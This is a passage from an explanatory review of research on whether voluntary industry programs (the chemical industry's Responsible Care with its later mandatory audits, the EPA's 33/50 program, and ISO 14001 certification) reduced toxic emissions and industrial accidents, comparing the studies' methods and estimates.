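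The working paper already contained signs of this. Its main model controls for what a plant emitted the year before, so the 5% is the extra pollution that membership adds in a single year. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead gave each plant a fixed effect, the estimate rose to 11%, though it was still not significant. The additional plants and changes to the model are more likely reasons for the jump to the published estimate than the choice of instruments. The published estimate for the full sample uses two instruments and the working paper's main estimate used three, but the working paper's result stayed at 5% without the third.

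Neither version found that membership reduced emissions on average. In the working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger repeated the analysis with unweighted pounds, with releases to water and land, and with only the plants whose owners joined or left. None of these variations showed a significant reduction. We can therefore be fairly confident that membership did not make the typical plant cleaner, but much less confident that it made plants 16% dirtier.

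Average toxicity-weighted air emissions per employee nevertheless fell faster at member plants during the 1990s, by 11.8% a year compared with 2.6% at other plants. A few very large emitters dominate these averages, whereas a model of percentage changes gives every plant the same weight. Some of the largest polluters among the members may therefore have made deep cuts while the typical member plant did no better than similar nonmember plants. Those reductions could have mattered a great deal to people living nearby, although federal rules on hazardous air pollutants may have forced some of the cuts.

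The working paper's results for different kinds of plants fit this explanation. The estimated effect of membership was more favorable for plants that had been dirty the year before than for plants that had been clean. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that the dirtiest plants learned from other members or felt pressure from them, while cleaner plants treated the label as a substitute for further cuts, which would be a form of moral hazard. Membership was estimated to cause a significant reduction in pollution in only about 1% of the yearly records for member plants, and a significant increase in about a third of them.

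### Membership and accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a far more favorable result for safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalizations, which companies must report to the US workplace safety regulator.

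Member plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for self-selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership reduced accidents at member plants by 69%. In their model, these plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year with the program and would have had 4.31 without it. On this account, members had the higher raw rate because they ran more dangerous plants to begin with.

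The estimated reduction was even larger, at 86%, for the accidents that the codes were most directly meant to prevent. These included chemical leaks, fires and explosions, as well as accidents in which investigators found violations of safety rules that overlapped with the codes. The effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant.

The correction relies on an instrument, the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. The law was going to make companies cut those pollutants anyway, so a company that emitted a lot of them could meet Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost and had reason to join for the publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the instrument has no direct connection with accidents, because burning off vapors before they leave a stack doesn't stop a worker from falling or a tank from bursting.

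The 69% figure is open to doubt because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and because the model's estimates are inconsistent. They imply that without the program, every 100 member plants would have had 6.70 accidents of the kinds the codes targeted, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. The total includes the targeted accidents, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

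The instrument is doubtful too. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, studied a later period and found that companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members. Their model controls for different things, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but an instrument should have a dependable link with joining. The disagreement matters because companies that emit mostly hazardous pollutants may also run riskier processes. The estimate would then understate the program's benefit if these companies were more likely to join, and overstate it if they were less likely to.

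Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which doesn't need an instrument. They estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. With about 1,000 member plants and average property damage of $26 million per accident, even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year. The matching estimate could be too low if members' plants were riskier in ways the data don't record. The program probably prevented some accidents, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

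### Why accidents might fall when pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by the costs and benefits of each improvement. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign a yearly report, face their peers at regional meetings and have their plants audit their own safety. These requirements draw managers' attention to safety, which can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, for example when someone notices that pressure is building in a reactor. Workers have an interest in cooperating, and the company may save on insurance and lawsuits. Cutting emissions more often requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Since the law did not restrict many of the chemicals in the inventory, a company that spent the money might get nothing back.

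This explanation fits the program's design. Requiring a company to have a procedure can work well when following the procedure is most of what the company has to do. It is less likely to work when the company also has to pay for something expensive that the rule doesn't mention. But the explanation does not account for an increase in emissions. If pollution cuts were too costly, members should have done about as well as non-members, as they did in the working paper, rather than 16% worse.

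Managers may also have cared more about accidents because an accident prompted the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that plants may have put the process safety code ahead of the pollution code. Another Bhopal would have been a disaster for the whole industry, while a few extra tons of solvent vapor would have drawn little notice outside the inventory.

Differences in measurement could also explain part of the contrast. A death or three hospitalizations is hard to overlook, but members that looked for leaks more thoroughly would have reported higher emissions even if their true emissions hadn't risen. More careful management could therefore lead to fewer recorded accidents and more reported pollution. None of these studies checked the reports against independent measurements.

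The contrast is also less striking without the most dramatic estimates. The working paper's result for emissions and the matching result for accidents together suggest that the program did little about pollution and prevented a modest number of accidents. That is roughly what one would expect from a code that called for better management but set no emissions targets and had no penalties that anyone used.

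The program seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm an accident at one chemical company did to the others increased after a major industry crisis and decreased once the industry had formed its self-regulatory program. If members really were having fewer accidents, outsiders had some reason to stop blaming the whole industry for each one. But the protection also extended to members' emissions, where outsiders had no such reason to be lenient, and it gave careful companies less reason to worry about careless ones.

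## Did mandatory outside audits improve Responsible Care members?

Responsible Care made outside audits mandatory starting in 2005, a common remedy when members of a voluntary program assess themselves. Two published studies compared how members' plants and other chemical plants changed after that date, one for toxic emissions and one for accidents. Neither found an improvement from the audits. The emissions evidence makes a large benefit unlikely, but serious accidents are so rare that the accident study could have missed even a large reduction.

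### Why the association changed the rules

When members assessed themselves, outsiders had little information about how they were doing. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that in 1992 a campaign organization, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The group tried again in 1998, after the association had introduced optional reviews by other members, and 25% of plants were willing and able to share the information.

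According to Phillips, performance had leveled off in some areas by 2002, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Members argued about whether to require certification by outside auditors. Some feared that audits would reduce the program to paperwork, and some pointed out that nobody had shown that management systems improve performance. The industry was also in a downturn, and no company wanted another audit. But most members expected certification to improve performance, and the American association became the first of its kind to require it.

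### What the auditor checks

Members can choose between two systems. The Responsible Care Management System (RCMS) covers health, safety, security and the environment. RC14001 extends the ISO 14001 standard to the same subjects and adds 27 requirements, such as considering transportation risks. RC14001 lets companies whose customers already want ISO 14001 avoid two separate audits.

Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and must renew every three years. Auditors visit the headquarters and a sample of other sites, which together make up 30% of a member's US sites, according to Kuraray's *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*. A company with a headquarters and nine plants could meet the rule with visits to the headquarters and two plants. DNV's *RC14001 & RCMS* states that RCMS doesn't require audits between renewals, so many plants can go three years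 without a visit from an outside auditor.

The auditors work for independent firms that must meet the association's criteria. ANAB's *Accreditation for RC14001* says that ANAB, a national accreditation body, is the only organization that approves firms for RCMS audits. Outside audits are a real change from self-assessment, but the association still writes the requirements.

Under the American Chemistry Council's 2019 specification, an RCMS auditor checks whether the company has ranked its risks, trained its staff, prepared for emergencies and investigated the causes of significant accidents. The company must also measure its performance, but it decides what to measure, how to measure it and what counts as good. It also decides how often to evaluate its legal compliance. The specification sets no emissions limit or minimum reduction, so a plant whose emissions rose could pass if the company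 had noticed the rise and followed its procedures.

The 2002 changes also required members to report performance figures, which the association would publish for each company. Because audits and publication were introduced together, a study of what happened after 2005 can't fully separate their effects. If the two together had no effect, though, that is some evidence that neither worked.

### Toxic emissions after certification

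In the final version of their study, published in 2019, Vidovic and colleagues followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, they found that the audits had no statistically discernible effect on average. The result held across various models, and they used instrumental variables to account for self-selection.

Self-selection is less likely to distort this before-and-after test than studies of the effect of joining. The association imposed audits on every member at once, and most members had joined long before anyone proposed the audits. Companies could avoid them only by leaving.

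Li and colleagues cited the same project as evidence that audits cut pollution. They relied on a conference draft from May 2013, in which Vidovic and colleagues found that certified plants cut more pounds of emissions than other plants but did not cut them at a faster rate. Li and colleagues suggested that audits could help reduce pollution where self-regulation had failed, even if they did not improve safety. The project's published result does not support that suggestion.

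A fuller draft from December 2013, covering 935 plants, helps explain the confusion. In a simple comparison, average emissions fell by about 58,000 pounds more at members' plants than at other plants. But when Vidovic and colleagues used logarithms to compare percentage changes, members' emissions fell by about 46% and other plants' by about 50%. The results differ because members' plants started with roughly twice the average emissions of other plants.

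The published study also let the effect of certification vary between plants, without assuming which kinds would respond, and found no detectable effect on average. The difference between the draft's results in pounds and in percentages would fit the pattern of the 1990s, when some of the largest polluters among members may have made deep cuts that the typical plant did not match. That difference doesn't show that the audits caused any such cuts.

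The draft's estimates also change over time. The table shows the difference between emissions at certified plants and the emissions expected from their earlier levels and the trend at other plants. These differences are calculated from the draft's model of percentage changes.

| Year | Estimated effect on emissions |
|---|---|
| 2005 | +10% |
| 2006 | +22% |
| 2007 | +24% |
| 2008 | +2% |
| 2009 | −10% |
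| 2010 | −12% |

The last two years were significantly better than 2005. Management systems may take several years to affect equipment and production, and by then members were in their second round of audits. But 2009 was a recession year. Members were more likely than other companies to make basic chemicals, and if demand for those fell further, their emissions would have fallen too. The model had no measure of each plant's output, so it can't distinguish the effects of better management from those of lower output. Crediting the audits with the good years while ignoring the bad ones would also be selective.

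### Accidents after certification

In their published study, Li and colleagues applied the same before-and-after method to accidents. They followed 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect of certification, whether or not they corrected for self-selection. In a supplement, they also estimated small, statistically insignificant reductions in injuries and hospitalizations.

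Serious accidents were rare. Their 2014 draft, which covered a larger set of 1,460 plants, recorded 150 in 16 years.

| Accidents per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Other plants | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Members' plants had 23 accidents in the six years after the requirement began. There were none in 2009 and five in 2010, so a single year can change the result. In the draft's main model, certification added an estimated 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% range from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. The average rate at members' plants was 0.81, so the audits could have cut accidents by about half or raised them by about three quarters without producing a significant result.

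One result in the supplement is more favorable to the audits, but it is unreliable. Li and colleagues applied a model like the one Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had used for the program's early years to the periods before and after certification. They found no significant link between membership and accidents from 1995 to 2004, but a reduction from 2005 to 2010 that was significant at the 10% level. The model uses the same doubtful instrument, the share of hazardous air pollutants in a company's emissions, which had almost no relationship with membership in the later period.

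### Why the studies found no effect

The simplest explanation for the emissions result is that the auditors checked practices rather than emissions. If a company can pass without cutting emissions, the audit gives it little reason to pay for expensive equipment. This is plausible, but we can't test it with the Responsible Care data, because audits under both permitted systems check practices. A test would need to compare members whose auditors checked emissions with members whose auditors checked only practices. Some studies of ISO 14001, which also relies on audits of practices, found improvements after certification, so such audits are not necessarily useless.

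Members might instead have made the worthwhile improvements before the auditors arrived. Li and colleagues argue something similar about accidents, saying that safety measures are cheap enough for companies to adopt out of self-interest. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found fewer accidents in the early years, which fits this explanation, although their estimate was shaky. The explanation fits emissions less well. Members' plants still emitted far more than other plants on average, and the industry's emissions kept falling throughout the period, so further cuts were evidently possible.

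Improvement among non-members could also hide a benefit from the audits, but only if it sped up after 2005, because the "before" comparison already includes any earlier catching up. In the December 2013 draft, emissions fell by about 6% a year across the whole sample from 1996 to 2004, then by about 5% a year at non-members' plants through 2010. Non-members' accidents hardly changed. These results show little sign of a sudden improvement outside the program, although non-members might have done worse without members' example.

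Low statistical power is a serious problem for the accident study and a smaller one for emissions. The December 2013 draft estimated that certification raised emissions by 5%, with a 95% range from a 12% reduction to a 26% increase. With that margin of error, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of about 23%. It could easily miss a cut of 5% or 10%, which might still be worth the cost of an audit.

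The timing and coverage of the audits make a modest benefit even harder to detect. Members knew from 2002 that certification was coming, so the studies would count any improvements made in preparation as part of the period before certification. The studies treated all members' plants as certified from 2005, although Phillips reports that only about 100 facilities had been certified by the spring of 2006. If 30% of plants had an audit and each cut its emissions by 10%, while the rest did not change, the average cut would be only 3%. But the audits were supposed to improve management across the whole company, so an effect limited to the plants that auditors visited would be disappointing.

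Private audits may also have displaced some public inspections. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Planned inspections are those not prompted by an accident or complaint. The studies of certification don't show whether the audits caused this difference or how much it mattered.

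### Companies that left

The studies don't establish whether the audits changed which companies belonged. The association had 191 member companies in 2000 and, according to Phillips, "more than 120" in 2006. Mergers and the weak economy may explain much of the drop, but some companies may have left to avoid the audits. If those companies were the poorer performers, certification could have raised the members' average performance even if no company improved.

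Li and colleagues excluded plants that moved into or out of the program. This made the comparison of plants that stayed cleaner, but it meant the researchers couldn't detect whether audits discourage careless members. Their membership records were also incomplete. They had a list through 2001 from Andrew King, of King and Lenox, and took later certification records from the association's website. They report that the association refused repeated requests for membership data, so they had to assume that companies listed in both 2001 and 2005 had belonged throughout.

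### Evidence since 2010

Both studies' data end in 2010, and there appears to be no independent evaluation with later data. The American Chemistry Council's own report, *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), says that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and sulfur oxide emissions per unit of output by 39%. It gives no figures for similar companies outside the program, and new regulations or the closure of old plants could have produced the same reductions.

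The American Chemistry Council's *U.S. Chemical Industry Celebrates 35 Years of Responsible Care®* (2023) describes members' rate of worker safety incidents as nearly five times better than that of US manufacturing as a whole. But manufacturing includes sawmills and foundries, where the work is very different, and large chemical companies may have had lower injury rates before the audits began. A useful update would follow the same members and similar non-members from before 2005 to the present, including the companies that left.

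## Who joined the EPA's 33/50 program, and did it cut toxic releases?

The 33/50 program, like Responsible Care, attracted large companies with large emissions. National releases of its 17 chemicals fell by more than half, and the country reached the program's final goal a year early. But more than a quarter of that fall came before the program existed, and researchers disagree about how much of the rest would have happened without it. Their estimates of the program's effect range from no reduction to a reduction of more than 45%.

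### The 1988 baseline

EPA launched the program in early 1991 but measured progress from 1988. The table gives EPA's final national totals, which count releases at the plant plus waste sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal.

| Year | Millions of pounds | Cut since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1,496 | |
| 1990 | 1,265 | 15% |
| 1991 | 1,016 | 32% |
| 1992 | 898 | 40% |
| 1994 | 748 | 50% |
| 1995 | 672 | 55% |

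Releases fell by 824 million pounds between 1988 and 1995, but 231 million pounds of that cut (28%) came by the end of 1990, before EPA had invited any companies to join. A stricter count of the program's effect would also exclude most of 1991, because EPA sent its first invitations that March and a much larger batch in July, which left companies little time to redesign a process before December. By the end of 1991, the country had made 58% of the eventual cut and almost reached the 1992 goal.

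The 1988 baseline also made pledges easier to keep. A company that had halved its emissions by 1990 could pledge a 50% cut and meet the pledge without any further cuts over the next five years. The 779 companies whose pledges EPA could measure against 1988 promised to cut a total of 370 million pounds, but they had already cut 164 million pounds (44% of that total) before the program began.

GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, gives EPA's reasons for using 1988 as the baseline. The 1988 data were the best available when EPA designed the program, and the agency wanted to recognize what companies had already done on their own.

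Some of the early reported cuts may not have been real. GAO cites a study of inventory reports in which 24% of plants changed how they estimated releases between 1989 and 1990, apparently with a net decrease of 27% in the releases they reported. Falling production also lowered releases in those years.

Releases fell 47% from 1990 to 1995, so the improvement holds even with a 1990 baseline. However, the National Academies noted that EPA's own evaluation could not separate the program's effect from that of other activities.

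### Which companies joined

The EPA counted 10,167 companies that released at least one of the 17 chemicals. It contacted about 7,555 of them, and 1,294 companies joined. They made up 13% of eligible companies but accounted for 62% of 1988 releases.

EPA wrote to the heaviest emitters first and followed up with them more often. Of that first group, 64% joined, compared with about 14% of the other companies it contacted. This recruitment effort doesn't fully explain the pattern, because heavier emitters were more likely to join even among companies that received the same invitation. In the first group, the companies that joined had released an average of 2.5 million pounds in 1988, while those that declined had released 1.0 million. Among companies invited in July 1991, the averages were about 134,000 pounds for those that joined and 69,000 for those that declined.

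In a summary of their research in Resources, Arora and Cason described studying more than 7,000 companies, about 1,100 of which had joined. Companies were more likely to join if they released more of the chemicals, released more kinds of them, or had more employees. But in some circumstances, companies with high releases per dollar of sales were less likely to join, probably because switching chemicals would have cost them more relative to their sales. The program clearly attracted large emitters, but it is less clear that it attracted companies with high releases for their size.

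Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found stronger signs of adverse selection. They studied 325 manufacturers with public financial data, about half of which had joined. On average, members had seven times as many employees as non-members and almost eight times the toxicity-weighted releases. In 1989 or 1990, 42% of members faced at least one enforcement action under the Clean Air Act, compared with 10% of non-members.

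Companies with heavier releases and companies that had drawn more attention from regulators were more likely to join, even after Innes and Sam allowed for company size and industry. A recent enforcement action raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Companies in states with more Sierra Club members were also more likely to join, perhaps because they feared that environmental groups would win stricter rules.

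Studies disagree about whether companies joined to appeal to consumers. Arora and Cason found more participation in industries that advertised heavily, which they took as a sign that companies wanted to impress consumers. Innes and Sam found that companies selling directly to consumers were no more likely to join, once they accounted for the risk of boycotts and the strength of local environmental groups. Companies with consumer brands may have joined to avoid boycotts and pressure from these groups rather than to increase sales.

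### Which plants took part

A company could join without enrolling all its plants. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, matched 1,268 member companies to 5,852 plants and found that only 1,033 of those plants took part.

In *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program*, Vidovic and Khanna (2010) examined which plants companies enrolled. (This is Neha Khanna, not Madhu Khanna, who co-wrote the study with Bi and an earlier one with Damon.) Within a company, plants with higher emissions were more likely to take part, even after weighting emissions by toxicity, but across companies they were no more likely to do so. Companies seem to have enrolled the dirtier of their own plants, even if those plants were fairly clean compared with other companies' plants.

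Companies with large emissions were more likely to join the 33/50 program, and they then chose their dirtier plants to participate. Vidovic and Khanna's comparison across companies doesn't contradict this, because they included only plants whose parent companies had already joined and so left out every company that declined.

### Members were already cutting faster

Between 1988 and 1995, members cut their releases by 64% and non-members by 40%. That period includes years before the program began, and the program's effect looks smaller when those years are separated out. The table shows the average yearly fall, calculated from EPA's totals.

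| | 1988–90 | 1990–95 | 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.8% | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Non-members | 3.6% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 7.2 | 6.1 | −0.6 |

Members' yearly cuts were already about seven points larger than non-members' before the program. Both groups made faster cuts during the program, with a gap of about six points, so a difference-in-differences comparison of these rates shows no benefit from the program.

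These totals can't settle the question, because a few very large emitters dominate them and they cover only two years before the program. The comparison may also understate the program's effect, since non-members may have improved because of it. Arora and Cason suggest that the program made safer substitutes more widely available. Still, the table shows why a study's result can depend on how it treats the years before 1991.

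### Six studies, with conflicting results

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1989 to 1993. They estimated each company's probability of joining, then used that probability to estimate how joining affected releases. They found a significant reduction, which Innes and Sam put at just under 19%. But Khanna and Damon didn't allow for changes over time that affected every company, so they may have credited the program with part of a general decline.

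In *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (2006), Gamper-Rabindran compared emissions before and after the 33/50 program, excluding two chemicals that US law was already phasing out because they damaged the ozone layer. According to Bi and Khanna's summary, releases fell significantly in some industries but not in others, and the effect also differed between air, water and land.

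In *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007), Vidovic and Khanna studied more industries, from 1991 to 1995. According to Bi and Khanna, the program's apparent effect disappeared once Vidovic and Khanna accounted for general trends and for the cuts companies had made before the program. This is the result one would expect from the national totals.

Innes and Sam then reached the opposite conclusion. They followed 319 of the manufacturers in their sample from 1989 to 1995, controlling for fixed differences between companies, general trends, and self-selection into the program. They estimated that joining cut toxicity-weighted releases by more than 45% of members' 1990 average. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the program's first full year.

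The last two studies used records of which plants took part, and they reached opposite conclusions. In a 2012 journal article, Vidovic and Khanna found that participation did not cause the fall in releases at the plants they studied. Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, also from 2012, found that participating plants cut releases significantly faster than others. In their 2008 draft, which covers 12,463 plants, the difference is about 35% a year.

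| Study | Who counts as a member | Comparison group | Estimated extra cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon (1999) | Chemical companies | Other chemical companies | Under 19% |
| Gamper-Rabindran (2006) | All plants of member companies | Plants of other companies | Varies by industry |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2007) | Companies in several industries | Other companies | None |
| Innes and Sam (2008) | Large manufacturers | Other manufacturers, mostly smaller | Over 45% |
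| Vidovic and Khanna (2010) | Participating plants | Other plants of member companies | None |
| Bi and Khanna (2008 draft) | Participating plants | All other eligible plants | About 35% a year |

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they cover different companies. Nationally, members cut releases faster than non-members before the program began. But in Innes and Sam's sample, members cut releases by 18.5% from 1988 to 1990, while non-members cut theirs by 35.5%. Adjusting for these earlier cuts therefore makes the program look worse in the national totals but better in their sample. Their sample is also a small and unusual part of the program, since most eligible companies were much smaller.

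Another part comes from comparing pounds instead of percentages. Innes and Sam's main model measures toxicity-weighted pounds, and members started with almost eight times as many as non-members. Suppose both groups had cut their releases by 34%, the average cut for non-members in the sample from 1991 to 1995. The difference in pounds cut between members and non-members would have equaled about 30% of members' 1990 releases, even if the program had done nothing.

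The model has other controls, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the 45% is real, but the estimate is probably too high. In the same data, members cut releases by an average of 50% from 1991 to 1995. That left them about 25% below where they would have been at the non-members' rate, before any correction for self-selection.

Bi and Khanna's large estimate partly reflects their better records of participation. When they treated every plant of a member company as a participant, as earlier researchers had, the estimated effect fell from 35% a year to about 6%. Averaging in the plants that didn't take part would by itself produce almost exactly this drop, because only about 18% of member companies' plants participated, and 18% of 35% is about 6%. The earlier studies could therefore have found little or no effect even if the program reduced releases at the plants that participated.

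Still, 35% a year is too large to take literally. The model measures releases in logarithms, so this rate compounds to a cut of 83% over five years, beyond any cut non-participants made. Member companies' total releases fell by only 55% in that time. The draft's estimate for plants that joined in 1991 is even larger and would imply that their releases almost vanished. Another model in the draft's appendix gives a more believable reduction of about a fifth.

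The two plant-level studies most likely disagree because they used different comparison groups. Both had better records, so those can't explain the difference. Vidovic and Khanna compared participating plants with other plants owned by member companies. This removes differences between companies, such as how much their managers cared about pollution, but it would miss an improvement that a company made at all its plants. Bi and Khanna compared participants with every other eligible plant. They could detect company-wide improvements, but might also credit the program with improvements that well-run companies would have made anyway.

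### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Two of the 17 chemicals were going to be phased out regardless of the program. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, the United States banned production of carbon tetrachloride and the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane from the start of 1996. The two accounted for 14% of releases in 1988 but about 27% of the national reduction between 1990 and 1995.

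The phase-out of two of the program's chemicals could make members look better than they were. In Bi and Khanna's data, those two chemicals made up about 17% of releases at participating plants and 10% at others, so a larger share of participants' pollution was due to end anyway. But when they analyzed the other 15 chemicals alone, the estimated effect fell only from 35% a year to 30%. The phase-out therefore inflated the program's achievements but doesn't fully explain the difference between participants and others.

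The national goal also survives this correction, though barely. Releases of the other 15 chemicals fell by 50% from 1988 to 1995.

### Toxicity and recycling

The program measured releases by weight, so a pound of lead counted the same as a pound of a common solvent. Four solvents (toluene, xylenes, methyl ethyl ketone and 1,1,1-trichloroethane) accounted for 68% of the national reduction through 1995, and the five metals on the list, including lead, mercury and cadmium, for 5%. Metal releases fell by about a quarter overall, although cadmium releases rose.

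The program therefore reduced harm by less than the headline figure suggests. But weighting releases by toxicity doesn't seem to explain why researchers disagree about the program's effect. Innes and Sam found a reduction with or without the weights, and Vidovic and Khanna found none either way.

EPA preferred that companies create less waste in the first place, but its measure of progress left out waste that they sent away to be recycled or burned as fuel. A plant could get full credit for capturing a solvent it had previously let evaporate and shipping it to a recycler, even if it used as much solvent as before. The plant's neighbors would still breathe cleaner air.

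Nobody knows how much of the cut came from recycling, because there are no figures on what plants recycled before 1991. GAO reports that EPA also wanted to ask how much of each plant's cut came from preventing waste, but the White House budget office refused permission. Recycling would bias a comparison of members and non-members only if one group turned to it more than the other.

Bi and Khanna estimated that each extra pollution-prevention technique a plant adopted for the 15 chemicals cut its releases of them by about 6%, apart from any effect of the program.

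### Did members get fewer inspections?

EPA did not promise members relief from enforcement, but Innes and Sam think they got some. They studied Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions at 1,257 plants. They estimate that by 1995, a company's membership had reduced inspections at its plants by 26% to 37%, depending on the model, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. Their models accounted for each plant's recent releases, so these reductions are not simply a response to lower pollution.

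Arora and Cason had found no sign that EPA favored 33/50 members. In 1993 EPA fined 23 companies under a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the eight that belonged to 33/50 received the highest fines. That is a much smaller set of cases, and it can't show how those eight would have fared outside the program. But they also point out that states do most of the enforcement, which makes it harder to see how a federal program could have arranged leniency.

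Companies that joined had recently faced unusual scrutiny, and some of that scrutiny would probably have eased without the program. Innes and Sam's models include past enforcement actions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. In the raw data, the share of members' plants inspected in a given year fell only from 32% to 30%, while the share for non-members rose from 25% to 28%, so members' plants were still more likely to be inspected. If regulators did reward members, the reward was modest, and companies may have joined hoping for more.

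### What happened after the program ended

Members kept the cuts they had made, but they were no longer reducing releases faster than non-members. In EPA's totals for 1996, the first year after the program, members' releases fell another 10% and non-members' fell 11%.

Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 manufacturing plants through 2013 and compared toxicity-weighted releases at participating plants with those at others, using fixed effects for each plant. In their main estimates, converted from logarithms, participants' releases were 22% lower during the program, 28% lower from 1996 to 2004 and 24% lower from 2005 to 2013 than expected from their earlier releases and the trend at other plants.

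Hoang and colleagues describe the later figures as additional reductions, but each one measures the difference from the years before the program. The three figures don't differ significantly from one another, so participants kept their early advantage without clearly extending it. That would still be valuable, because a five-year program that lowers a plant's emissions for two decades produces most of its benefit after the program ends.

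Other models in the same paper produce very different estimates. One uses EPA's first round of invitations as an instrument and roughly doubles the estimated effect. Hoang and colleagues defend the instrument by saying that EPA chose the first companies to invite from *Fortune* magazine's rankings, not for their emissions. But EPA says it chose the companies with the largest releases, which makes the instrument hard to trust. A third model, which accounts for each plant's releases in the previous year, estimates an effect of only about 7% during the program and fails a statistical test of its instruments.

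Participants also reduced releases of chemicals that the program did not target. In 2005–2013 the estimated gap for those chemicals was 44%, larger than the gap for the targeted ones. Hoang and colleagues interpret this as a spillover, in which managers applied what they had learned to other pollutants. But plants that were going to modernize anyway would show the same pattern. Because the gap was larger for chemicals outside the program, some of it probably comes from something other than the program.

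The evidence suggests that participants' efforts to innovate faded. Participating plants reported about 0.6 additional prevention measures a year for the targeted chemicals during the program, 0.1 additional measures a year over the next nine years, and no additional measures after that. Hoang and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Carmen Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam, which found that members filed more environmental patents while the program ran and fewer after it ended. Releases can stay lower without continued innovation, though, because a plant that has replaced a solvent has little reason to switch back.

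### Which findings hold up

The findings about who joined are the most secure. Members had much larger releases than non-members in every comparison, including among companies that EPA invited at the same time. It is less certain that members also had high releases for their size, because only Innes and Sam clearly found this, and only among large manufacturers.

Companies also cut the targeted chemicals faster than other chemicals. Releases of the program's chemicals, excluding the two that deplete ozone, fell 40% from 1990 to 1995, while releases of the inventory's other chemicals fell 25%. This comparison includes companies whether or not they joined, so self-selection can't distort it. But in 1990 Congress had marked the program's chemicals for future air pollution limits, which gave companies another reason to start with them. EPA had also picked chemicals it thought companies could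 feasibly reduce.

The effect of joining is less certain. The evidence is more favorable than for Responsible Care's effect on emissions, and it seems more likely than not that joining led to some reduction at participating plants. Several of the more believable estimates put the reduction at around 20%, but they come from models that may not fully correct for self-selection. The effect across member companies as a whole was probably much smaller, because most of their plants never took part.

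A company's pledge did not guarantee that it would cut releases further. The 186 companies that missed their targets released 1% more in 1995 than in 1990, and all of their 14% cut came before EPA asked them to reduce releases.

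## Does ISO 14001 attract cleaner or dirtier plants, and do they improve after certification?

American plants that sought ISO 14001 certification in the standard's early years were probably slightly dirtier than similar plants in the same industry, although one large study concluded that ISO 14001 attracted cleaner companies. Several studies found better legal compliance or lower emissions after certification, a better record than Responsible Care's. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the evidence doesn't show that outside audits caused it.

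### How a plant gets certified

In the American studies, each certificate belongs to a single plant, so a company can certify only some of its plants. According to Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a plant seeking certification reviews all its environmental practices, draws up an action plan, assigns responsibilities, and plans how to correct problems. An outside auditor then checks the system against the standard, and auditors return every year.

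ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, and plants with poor legal records can be certified. A certified plant must commit to obeying environmental law, but it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

The plant hires and pays its own auditor. Potoski and Prakash cite an estimate that setting up a system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. An EPA official told them that large plants spend about $1 million on average. Managers at three certified plants all complained about the paperwork.

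Auditors have a reason not to fail the clients who pay them. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, point to accounting scandals as evidence that outside certification doesn't guarantee honesty. They add that a plant can change its practices after the auditor has left. If a certifier became known for passing everyone, its certificates would eventually lose value, but that takes time, and buyers may not know one certifier from another.

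Audits also carry a legal risk because they may uncover violations that a regulator could punish. About 25 states protected companies that promptly disclosed and fixed these violations. Potoski and Prakash found no sign that plants in those states were more likely to certify.

### What a certificate tells a distant buyer

A manufacturer can't easily see how a distant supplier handles its waste, but it may suffer if the supplier has an accident that interrupts deliveries or a scandal that damages both companies' reputations. King and colleagues reasoned that if suppliers use certification to reassure such buyers, plants with distant or foreign buyers should certify more often.

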